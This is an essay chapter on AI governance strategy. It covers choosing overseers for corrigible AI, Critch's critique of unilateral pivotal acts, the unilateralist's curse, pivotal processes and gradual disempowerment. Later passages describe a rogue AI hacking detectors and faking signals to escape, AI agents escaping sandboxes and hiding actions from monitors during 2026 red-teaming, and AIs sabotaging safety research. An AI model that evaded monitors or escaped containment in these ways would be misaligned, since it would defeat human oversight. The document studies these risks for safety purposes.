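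Independent reviewers could at least point out that a question is still open. One of Dai's readers suggested dividing the work among three AI systems: one would study philosophy without acting on it, another would make plans for human institutions, and a third would follow instructions. Training the third to obey might leave the first free to reach awkward conclusions. Dai's objection would still apply to the people reading those conclusions, who would have to decide which to believe.

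In another discussion of corrigible AI, one participant argued that success would depend mostly on how well the humans could judge philosophical arguments, and much less on how well the AI could. Another was more hopeful, because some people clearly make philosophical progress. But that progress usually takes generations of argument, and overseers in a hurry may have only a few months.

### Who the overseers should be

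Harms thinks the overseers need real wisdom, a deep love of humanity and the strength to resist corruption even with ultimate power. If no such people exist, he says, corrigibility is "a doomed strategy". He likes to imagine a group of five people whom various governments have chosen for being wise, benevolent and stable. The AI would obey the group's consensus, and institutions such as courts would handle disputes among the members. He thinks the board of a nonprofit with a good record would be a worse but still plausible choice. He fears that even a supermajority of all humanity would be too foolish.

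A consensus rule lets one sensible member block a bad order, whereas when separate groups can each act alone, the least cautious group decides whether the act happens. The rule also stops a single corrupt member from using the AI alone. It doesn't protect against a false belief that all five members share, and they may share many if they have read the same reports and talked to the same AI.

Dai told Harms that needing such people might be a dealbreaker. Dai did not trust governments to find five of them and was not sure of finding five personally. Dai might have reconsidered if the AI were very good at helping its overseers become wise and stable, for example through outstanding ability in philosophy. Dai would also have needed some way to know that the overseers would still want to be benevolent after long reflection, and were not just behaving well while they had little power.

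Harms thought that suitable groups existed, and that he would have a good chance of finding one given a year, plenty of money and access, and no pressure on him. He would ask people he trusted how they would go about it, and look for names that several of them suggested independently. He would favour older people who had come through intense pressure without changing deeply, who changed their minds when shown a good argument, and who had little to gain personally. He would also want a varied group, since agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who think differently.

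Dai replied that this resembles the problem of making sure an AI is safe. The selectors see how candidates behave in one situation and then put them in a very different one. Candidates who want the job can also learn to look wise. A trial period would reveal little unless it gave them real power over the world, and then it would no longer be a trial. Harms admitted that he could not reliably choose well if people were trying to manipulate, deceive or pressure him. The admission is damaging because a position controlling a superintelligence would be worth more than any other job in history, and many people would try very hard to get it.

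Harms also said that he did not trust the world's governments to agree on anything, let alone on five people to run the future. Dai asked why he had then presented the idea as one he liked without mentioning his doubts, and warned that false hope about AI safety could make it harder to stop dangerous research. Harms agreed that false hope was a risk, and said he did not expect governments to choose such a group. But he said he would be very happy if they did, and that people need a clear picture of success to achieve it. Harms accepts that his plan fails if Dai is right and nobody can find wise enough overseers. The only recourse he sees then is to stop research into more capable AI until humanity is better prepared.

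## The case against planning to act alone

Even if Harms found overseers wise enough to control a corrigible AI, those overseers would have to decide whether to order a pivotal act on their own authority or seek the consent of the people it would affect. Critch thinks AI companies should not even plan to act alone, because he expects the plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out.

Critch made this case in April 2022 in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, which argues against one kind of pivotal act, in which a company uses AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counts a method as forceful if it violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, a company might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their hardware. It might also flood the media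 with machine-written campaigns until the law closed a competitor down, or demonstrate a frightening weapon and tell the others to stop "or else".

His objections therefore don't apply to gentler pivotal acts, such as the uploads Arbital describes, although Mayer complains that many people hear "pivotal act" and picture someone using AGI to take over the world.

### The argument for using force

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same argument, which has three steps:

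1. AGI is a dangerous technology that could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware, such as nanotechnology that attacks GPUs, or drones that disable electronics with a small electromagnetic pulse.

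Critch accepts steps 1 and 2, though in step 2 he would rather say "the world allows" than "the group allows", because the first group is not the only one that could stop the others. He denies that step 3 follows, because a company will probably develop other abilities that surprise people before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential, neutral outsiders who had thought such abilities impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can then help to regulate AI. He still wants technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure, but he objects to one company doing all the work and making all the judgements.

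He is right about the logic. Step 3 needs the further premise that nobody else will stop the other projects in time. A supporter of the argument can add that premise, but then has to defend it.

One reader thought Critch conceded too much by accepting step 2. The reader suggested that the first group might keep people safe by distributing vaccines against new viruses and helping rivals reach compromises. It could also promise to shut down any AI that attacked people, which would break far fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance. The reader later granted that attackers often have the advantage and that less cautious projects might overtake a careful leader.

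At least a dozen people told Critch in earnest that AGI companies should shut each other down by force because otherwise nobody would. Others said half-jokingly that an AI company should melt the world's chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but said they didn't mean it when he questioned them. Critch wanted to discourage the jokes too, because they could badly frighten listeners who can't tell whether the speaker is serious.

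### What the plan does before anyone acts

A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that these people will struggle to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will then stop supporting the company. He also expects distrust inside the company as the team grows, its members know each other less well, and some leave to work elsewhere. A new employee who questions the plan may start to look like somebody who will betray it.

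If the company eventually controls a powerful AI, its staff will want to use it to "finally make a difference" before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Critch thinks this pressure could lead them to do something rash that makes extinction more likely.

The competitors will probably hear about the plan from employees who change jobs. They will then be in a race where the winner takes everything, including the chance to try out its own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their lives, because an attack on their hardware could accidentally kill people nearby. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that they will worry about the planner destroying the world by mistake. That will make them more desperate to win the race and carry out a pivotal act of their own.

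These are forecasts, and Critch does not support them with examples of real companies. The prediction about rash action is the most damaging to the case for careful oversight. Overseers who spend a year questioning a corrigible AI may make very few mistakes, but a team that expects its competitors to attack will not feel able to take that long. The plan also attracts the wrong overseers. Harms would look for people who have little to gain personally and who change their minds in response to good arguments, whereas a company planning to act alone needs people who will stay committed when outsiders object.

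Giving up the plan to act alone would not remove all of competitors' fear. A company whose AI could disable every data centre on Earth might change its policy in an afternoon, and its competitors would know that. They would need a way to check what the AI was doing, or an outside body with the power to stop the company from ordering the AI to act.

### Who should be able to shut down a runaway AI

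Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible country developing one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices that people could deploy quickly over a wide area, since they would do much less collateral damage than explosives or a campaign of brainwashing. But he thinks AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build these devices.

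Part of his reason is that invading other people's property to destroy their equipment is frightening enough when humans do it. If an AGI carries out or even just recommends the attack, people also have to worry that the AGI is deceptive or misaligned in some way they don't understand. The rest is that the plan causes racing and fear among competitors.

A public agency with pulse devices would avoid some of these problems. It would not be competing with the companies it might have to shut down, so they would have less reason to race against it. It could test the devices beforehand on old computers in a desert instead of relying on a new AI's forecast of what would happen. But if the agency belonged to one country, other governments might well regard the devices as weapons aimed at them. Critch assigns the job to "humanity", but someone would still have to choose a particular institution to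 look after the equipment.

### Pessimism about institutions

One reader complained that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who discuss pivotal acts generally imagine a world like that of 2022, in which they are worried about extinction and most organisations are not. Telling them that the United Nations should deal with the problem does little good if they cannot make the United Nations care. The reader thought these people had made no error of logic and were simply much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions. The reader added that people generally oppose acting alone, for the reasons Critch gives, if they expect those institutions to listen.

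Another reader suspected that many supporters of pivotal acts also expect them to fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work. The reader suggested that the libertarian background of some founders of the AI safety field might partly explain their low opinion of governments.

The reply answers the charge of fallacy, except for people who never considered outside help. It does less to show that their pessimism is justified. An institution that ignored a warning in 2022 may respond differently to a demonstration several years later, and people can prepare for that moment. A shock may change officials' priorities without making them wiser. One of Critch's readers used COVID-19 as an example. If somebody had already met everyone at the American drug regulator, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials when the pandemic began, rapid approval would have been much easier to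 get. Even MIRI now tries to persuade governments, so very pessimistic people may still think persuasion is worth attempting.

The same reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which any realistic plan needs some of each and having less of one means needing more of the other. Someone who could build a perfectly safe, godlike AI in a basement would not need anyone's support, and someone who already ruled the world would not need the AI. Critch liked this and added that technical ability is more useful for acting alone, while political ability is more useful for respecting other people's boundaries and consent.

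Critch also revised his wording after a reader objected to his phrase "legitimate" regulation. The reader said the word blurs several complaints together, such as that something does harm, that officials have not approved it, or that other people will be angry about it. Critch changed the passage to refer to a "broader base of consensual actors". That makes his objection harder to dismiss as deference to officials, since a company that melts its competitors' chips has acted without their consent even if a regulator approves.

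### Whether the idea of a pivotal act is useful

Critch objects to forceful pivotal acts, but some researchers would prefer to drop the whole concept. The LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) argues that people misuse the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years. One commenter replied that it would be better to stop using the term.

This critic thought the term draws an artificial line between actions that count and actions that don't, and encourages people to think up heroic ones. The critic called the result a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Inventing nanobots that destroy every GPU is a much clearer task than the messy work of making AI safer, but it may also be much harder. The critic challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

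A defender of the concept answered that AGI destroys the world by default, and that humanity will not reach a good future unless somebody deliberately takes major action. Even if heroes are rare in history, that does not affect how a completely new technology turns out. If humanity were in the one situation that required heroics, people who relied on a general suspicion of heroics would not recognize it and would die. The defender also thought specific plans look harder than vague ones mainly because people can see what might go wrong with them.

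In reply, the critic said that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down safely. But engineers make nuclear power stations safe mostly by improving many different parts and adding layers of protection, so that one failure does not spread. The critic argued that most safety comes from work other than heroic action, without claiming that heroic action always fails.

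A rule of thumb can have exceptions, as the defender says, but anyone who claims one should have evidence about the particular case. AGI is new, but that does not show that only a single drastic act will control it. The critic distinguished two claims the defender might be making. The first, that no gradual route to safety exists, is very strong, and the critic found it highly implausible. The second, that gradual routes exist but take work, is plausible, but it is also a reason to do that work. The critic suggested, for example, that developers may increasingly want alignment because aligned systems perform better, but did not expect this to be enough.

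The critic argues that dividing actions into pivotal and non-pivotal can also distort other judgements. People start to divide AIs into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those too weak, and then divide safety tools into those that work on strong AIs and those that work only on weak ones. As a result, they give little credit to a tool that makes each new generation of AI slightly easier to inspect, although several such tools together might prevent a disaster.

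But the concept does force people to say how their plans end. Another participant pointed out that many plans sound helpful but would not get anyone out of the acute risk period, and that some would not do so even if all were carried out together. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe state a plan is supposed to reach. The critic also wanted somebody to try thinking about the problem in these sharply divided terms, despite expecting this to fail, but wanted many other people to look at it in different ways.

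### The unilateralist's curse

Critch's warnings are mostly about hostile or frightened people. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that acting alone is also risky when everyone is calm and wants the best for humanity. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether it would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm than good, it will still happen if just one of them misjudges it. The more people who can take the action, the more likely it is that at least one will make that mistake. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

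One example is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process. He realised that this could produce an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. Other scientists were in a position to make the same discovery, and some may have kept quiet too. When war broke out, Rotblat thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

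Overseers who believe that a rival is about to finish a lethal AI would be in much the same position. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat made the wrong choice. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a farmer, was wrong to import a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

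If each of N people has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five people and a 10% chance each, P is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. In their model, each person's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person has about a 16% chance of thinking the act is good. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%.

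In the model, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, which causes trouble even though nobody is selfish or biased. As a group grows, the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it.

It may therefore be dangerous to let five careful companies each make a decision separately, even if any one of them could safely be trusted with it alone. If each of five groups of overseers had a 1.45% chance of approving the same harmful act, at least one group would approve it about 7% of the time. This is worse if the act is irreversible, because the other four cannot undo it. If the act is reversible, they may be able to, though Bostrom and colleagues note that people still waste resources undoing mistakes and may waste more in a tug-of-war.

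Supporters of pivotal acts can use the same calculation. A single developer can also impose the release of an AGI on everybody else, and the developer most likely to release a dangerous one is whoever most overestimates its safety. That risk is much of the reason for wanting to stop the other projects. The curse is a reason to require wider agreement for both decisions, but how to obtain that agreement is a separate problem.

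### Requiring other people to agree

The obvious remedy, requiring everyone to approve the act, would also block many good acts. If five independent judges each have a 10% chance of approving a harmful act and a 90% chance of approving a good one, all five will approve a harmful act only once in 100,000 times, but they will all approve a good one only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), because the most pessimistic judge decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

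A majority vote approves slightly more harmful acts than unanimity does, but it also approves nearly all of the good ones. The table uses the same invented figures and includes a case where the judges' errors are correlated. In that case, all five share the same judgement, right or wrong, half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| Who decides | Harmful act happens, independent errors | Harmful act happens, correlated errors | Good act happens, independent errors | Good act happens, correlated errors |
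|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 25% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| One person chosen in advance | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 5.4% | 99% | 95% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 5% | 59% | 75% |

A majority vote also comes close to the best possible result in Bostrom and colleagues' model. They suggest that people who cannot hold a vote should try to predict its result and act only if they expect a majority in favour. Even a rule that only the tallest person may act would remove the group's tendency to act too often, though it would not protect against that person's own mistakes.

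Deciding who votes is harder. If only those able to carry out a pivotal act could vote, the voters would be the few companies or governments that had built a sufficiently powerful AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this can skew the vote by excluding people who chose not to develop an ability they thought dangerous. They also describe a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and suggest that the others might reasonably exclude it. They leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote, which for a pivotal act would mean every living person.

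A person who cannot consult anyone can still be more cautious. In an auction, the winner has often overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Someone considering a unilateral act can similarly ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the act and decided against it. In one version of the model, an agent who shares the decision with one other should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54, on a scale where a typical error is 1. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that acting separately is not enough to make all agents subject to the unilateralist's curse. That is fair, but agents can make this calculation only if they know roughly how many others could act and how large their own errors tend to be, and it works fully only if the others are cautious too.

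*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, citing a passage where Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support them. Dissidents and eccentrics made much progress by doing things that most people around them opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little extra boldness did them good, even if the curse was real.

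The historical record is also a poor guide to pivotal acts because it comes from a world that survived every past mistake. People can tolerate many failed experiments by individuals if each failure does limited harm and the successes spread. They have much less reason to tolerate an experiment that might start a nuclear war, even if most people who acted alone have been right.

Correlated errors change which safeguard people should rely on. When any one of the five actors may act alone, correlation reduces the risk of a harmful act from 41% to 25%, because their mistakes more often coincide. But it greatly weakens the protection of requiring unanimity, raising the risk from 0.001% to 5%. If their errors coincided completely, every rule in the table would have the same 10% risk as a single actor.

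Harms's five overseers could come close to that if they all relied on the same reports and the same AI. Five governments with separate intelligence services would probably make fewer identical mistakes, unless they all used AI from the same company.

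## Reaching the same result through many smaller steps

Critch thinks the world has to change, but he objects to one company changing it by itself. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published in June 2022, two months after he criticised plans to act alone, he separates the result people want from the way they reach it. He defines a pivotal outcome as the safer state of the world that a pivotal act aims for, and a pivotal process as a series of smaller steps by several institutions or states that together produce it.

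His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household gadgets, becomes much more secure, and a worldwide network of devices stands ready to emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this network on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. But if one country's engineers designed the pulse devices, several companies built them, and each government installed them on its own territory, that would be a pivotal process, even if the finished network were identical.

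Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, but concludes that no single actor should try to achieve the whole result. He thinks a process of many smaller steps would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would not alarm everyone the way a plan to act alone does. He expects cooperation between governments and companies to be very difficult, and does not predict that they will manage it.

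A series of smaller steps could give the overseers of a corrigible AI some of the chances to correct mistakes that they would lose with a pivotal act. Suppose ten countries install the pulse devices one after another, and the first discovers that thunderstorms set them off. It has lost some computers, which it can replace, and the other nine can wait for a better design.

### What the immune system would require

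Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the pulse devices and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring, and whether this world dictatorship would stay friendly to its own citizens. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are, and that nobody could judge whether Critch had a gentler plan until Critch described it in more detail.

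Critch had admitted that the example needed many more details. He asked readers to assume that the network would make the world safe, because he wanted to discuss how people might build it. But Yudkowsky's questions also apply to building it. If a country refuses to install the devices, forty governments must either leave a gap in the network or use force, just as one company would. The governments would have fewer countries to coerce, though, since some would have joined willingly.

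A series of smaller steps can also produce the powerful controlling structure that Mayer expects every pivotal act to need. Once a network can destroy any computer on Earth, people's chances of dismantling it depend on who controls it, however gradually it was built.

Other readers tried to fill in the details. One suspected that a non-nuclear pulse device would be a small explosive warhead, so the network would be a set of missiles, and a false alarm would launch one. The same reader asked what would happen if the missiles were in the United States and the suspected AI was in Russia or China. Governments could agree to fire only within their own borders, but then the network could not reach an AI in a country that did not join the agreement.

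The readers also discussed whether a rogue AI could hack the network. Yudkowsky had asked whether the network would resist even Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. One reader answered that Rowhammer works only when attackers know the exact hardware and software and can run their own code on the machine, often for a long time. Engineers can already prevent this by building machines that run a fixed program, accept very little outside input and continually compare their results with those of two identical computers.

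Another reader thought this would not work for the part of the network that detects rogue AIs. A detector has to take in a lot of complicated information, and people have to keep updating it as AIs change, so it cannot run a fixed program. An AI that hacked the detector could keep it silent while moving to computers out of range of the pulses. The AI could also fake the signal confirming that a device had fired.

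Both readers may be right, because the pulse device can be a simple machine even if the detector can't. A human could then be required to confirm each alarm before the device fires. That would prevent many mistaken pulses, but it would give a real rogue AI more time to escape. People can usually recover from a mistaken pulse, unless it hits something like a hospital, but they may never recover from failing to stop a rogue AI.

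### When a harmless plan leaves the danger in place

Another of Critch's readers pointed out that a "safer" plan could mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster, or one that leaves a disaster from any cause less likely. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator banned testing for the virus. The ban prevented any harm from bad tests, but the reader thought the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a pivotal process might cause very little damage while somebody outside it builds an AI that kills everyone.

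The reader also worried that a plan with many actors and stages would hide the step that is supposed to save the world, making its flaws harder to find. Each extra stage also adds a chance of failure. If a plan has ten necessary parts and each independently has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 60% chance of working (0.95¹⁰).

But extra parts make a plan stronger when they back each other up. If three independent safeguards each stop 70% of rogue AIs, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, get past all three. Secure software, inspections of data centres and pulse devices could each make up for some failures of the others, but an immune system that needs every country to take part is fragile because it fails if one country stays out.

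The reader preferred something more targeted than destroying every GPU. For example, thousands of fast uploaded researchers could track the world's AGI projects and intervene only where one was becoming dangerous. If the search for good options showed that a process was most likely to succeed, the reader would choose it, but it would be a mistake to rule out single acts in advance.

A critic answered that thinking in terms of pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual plans, such as a programme with an 80% chance of making 20% of AI developers per year take safety seriously. If the programme works, and each year convinces a fifth of the remaining developers, it will have convinced about two-thirds of all developers after five years. This would be a great improvement, but the remaining third could still include one that destroys the world. The programme would end the danger only if the convinced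 developers could restrain the rest, perhaps by supporting a law.

The two also disagreed about how likely a pivotal act was to be the solution. The critic put the chance at 2–5%, while the reader thought that most of humanity's hope lay in one. The critic suggested that people who expect disaster anyway are more willing to gamble. The reader denied that a pivotal act was a gamble and compared it to a specific key for a specific lock. The reader added that even somebody who saw only a 10% chance of needing such an act should want people to discuss it openly, so that they would be better prepared if they needed one. That is a good argument for public discussion, but it does not justify a company preparing privately.

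### A treaty and a different use for AI

By 2025, supporters of a gradual route had more detailed plans than the immune system proposal. MIRI researchers drafted a treaty as part of the institute's campaign for a worldwide halt. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. Governments would track AI chips, inspect how people used them and ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI that was safe.

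The draft is a much better answer to Yudkowsky's question about monitoring than the immune system is. Training a very capable AI currently takes many specialised chips, so inspectors would not need to watch every telephone. Governments could start by registering the chips, then have inspectors look for hidden ones, and only then rely on a limit. If inspectors kept missing data centres that volunteers had hidden as a test, governments would find out before everyone's safety depended on the inspections.

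The drafters thought the treaty was technically strong enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it straight away, but they acknowledged that governments lacked the political will. They also warned that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

Some people worry that researchers would never feel ready to lift a ban. One participant in an online discussion replied that researchers could test their theories on AIs designed for limited tasks and gradually make those AIs more capable. This would let them learn something during the ban, but they would have to agree on which AIs were limited enough to allow.

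The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants to use AI to make AI safer. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he writes that civilisation needs to get better at making new AI systems safe, measuring how dangerous they are, and holding back development when necessary. AIs could help with all three. Better safety methods would then let people build more capable AIs safely, and those AIs could improve the methods further.

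Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are good enough to speed up this work enormously but cannot overpower humanity, given the safeguards in place. Corrigible AI would suit his plan well. No single order would have to end the acute risk period, so overseers would mostly give modest orders, such as to look for flaws in a training method, and they could check the answer before acting on it.

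The plan has weaknesses, several of which Carlsmith discusses. The AIs might sabotage safety research while appearing to help, or become dangerous before they become useful. People might also be unable to tell good research from bad. In another online discussion, one participant was optimistic because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Another thought that anybody who relied on this was "pretty much a non-player" in alignment research. How much easier checking is probably depends on the question. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a claim that a new kind of superintelligence will be safe.

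AI also speeds up the work that makes AI more capable. A November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). For Carlsmith's plan to work, safety research has to keep up with that acceleration, or somebody has to slow AI development.

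### When a process keeps mistakes recoverable

A plan's mistakes do not become recoverable merely because many institutions carry it out. In the earlier formula for expected loss, p(1 − dr)L, a process can lower L, the loss from each mistake. It can also raise d and r, the chances that people notice the mistake in time and are able to undo it. It does this reliably only if five conditions hold:

1. Each step is small enough for people to bear the harm if it is wrong.
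2. People have time to learn from one step before taking the next.
3. Several independent actors can stop the process.
4. Special powers expire unless people renew them.
5. No step removes the power to go back.

People can break a plan into small steps and still take them too quickly. Suppose a government introduces a new monitoring rule every six months, but each rule takes two years to show its effects. By the time officials discover that the first rule was a mistake, they have introduced three more and may be about to introduce another. They will find it hard to tell which rule caused the trouble, and the later rules may depend on the first.

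The power to stop can also make a process less safe. If every country can switch off its own part of the immune system, citizens have some protection against a corrupt central authority. But a rogue AI then has to persuade or deceive only one government to get a safe place to run. One compromise would let any country suspend part of the system for a few weeks, giving people time to investigate a mistake, but require a majority to abolish the whole system.

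An expiry date means that a power's supporters have to argue for renewing it, instead of its opponents having to get it repealed. But the people who set the date can also remove it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An expiry date on a limit to AI training would also be risky, because a reckless developer could collect chips and wait for the limit to expire. It may be better to put early expiry dates on the most intrusive powers, such as searching private buildings, and keep the limit in place until governments decide to change it.

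Reversing a handover to AI requires people who can still do the work, as well as the legal right to take it back. An electricity company might give an AI emergency control of its grid under an arrangement its board can cancel at any time. After fifteen years, though, the human operators could have retired without anyone training replacements. The company could keep the option open by paying a few people to run the grid by hand one day each month, although this would look wasteful as long as they weren't needed.

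### How small steps can add up to an irreversible loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious difficulty for any gradual plan, which is that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and spread ideas. If AI fills more and more of these roles, institutions can succeed while doing less of what people want.

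The losses can reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to fear a strike. The companies can use their wealth to lobby for laws that let them replace more workers, who then have less money and influence to object. No manager has to want the final result, because each one who replaces a department may just be trying to keep up with a competitor.

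Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks from AI. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, while an accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms. A pivotal process avoids the sudden change that would make a mistaken pivotal act so dangerous, but it can still contribute to a loss that builds up gradually.

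A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can get past the fifth condition. Suppose that each step in a process removes 2% of people's remaining power to reverse it, and that they need at least half of their original power to succeed. After 34 steps, they have 0.98³⁴, or just over 50%, of that power left. The next step takes them below half, but anybody who judged it separately would conclude that it left almost all of their remaining power intact.

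People therefore need to measure the total loss as well as each step. Before approving another use of AI, for example, a government could ask what share of essential services people could still run without AI. If that share had fallen from 90% to 60% in ten years, the government could refuse further uses until it had rebuilt some of that ability. But it would have to set this limit while it could still enforce it.

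Cultural influence would be harder to measure. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms pointed out that no being has ever had a personal connection with a large share of humanity. Even a charismatic politician can't hold private conversations with a billion people, but an AI might be able to, and it might remember them all. If people formed most of their opinions in these conversations, they could still vote to reduce the AI's role, but they might no longer want to.

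The paper describes a danger but does not prove it will happen. Voters might notice their declining influence early and tax AI companies more heavily, or reserve important jobs for people. The most pessimistic version also requires AI to replace people in nearly all the roles that give them influence. But the argument does show that having many participants is not enough to prevent the danger, because if every company fears losing business by stopping first, none will stop even though each of them could.

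Corrigible AI doesn't remove this difficulty, because it would obey each order to take over another job. But it could help people see the difficulty. Overseers could ask it to forecast what would happen if every other organisation gave the same order, and it should answer honestly. The overseers would still need a way to act together on the answer.

### The pauses and agreements of 2026

AI companies provided several small tests of gradual restraint in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

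OpenAI soon paused training again, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described as its second pause in three months. In September, a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

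This is a good example of learning between steps. The agents found flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about. One was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, so the pause also helped other organisations that use it. But eleven days is a short time to check a complicated system. OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also let agents hide from its monitors, which is weaker than saying that no such route existed.

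Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found flaws. They reported in October that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Being able to inspect OpenAI's systems did not give them the power to make it wait until they had checked the fixes.

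No accident prompted Anthropic's restraint that autumn. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

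Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay was only partial, because smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. It would also end unless the company chose to extend it, so the risky work would restart by default. This differs from an expiry date on a government's emergency powers, which protects people if officials do nothing.

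Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model, one of its most advanced, to help create the next. This is one of the clearest attempts to put time between steps. But Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributed the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

Harms told Wiblin that individual researchers face the same pressure. Some are worried about AI but feel powerless, and they notice that somebody at another company is not worried. They conclude that they had better build the technology themselves, since they will at least be careful. If enough careful people reason this way, none of them slows down.

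In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the pace of development. The next month, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices independently. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law would make all companies comply. He proposed that American law require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could forbid the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent experts would also work inside each company with the same access as its employees.

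Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal for flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. Such a limit could leave room for correction because people could raise it in stages as they learned more, but they would first have to agree on how to measure an intelligence greater than their own.

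Governments moved more slowly. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China about superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help a government find out whether an accident or an attack caused a data centre to fail, but it does not limit what anyone may build.

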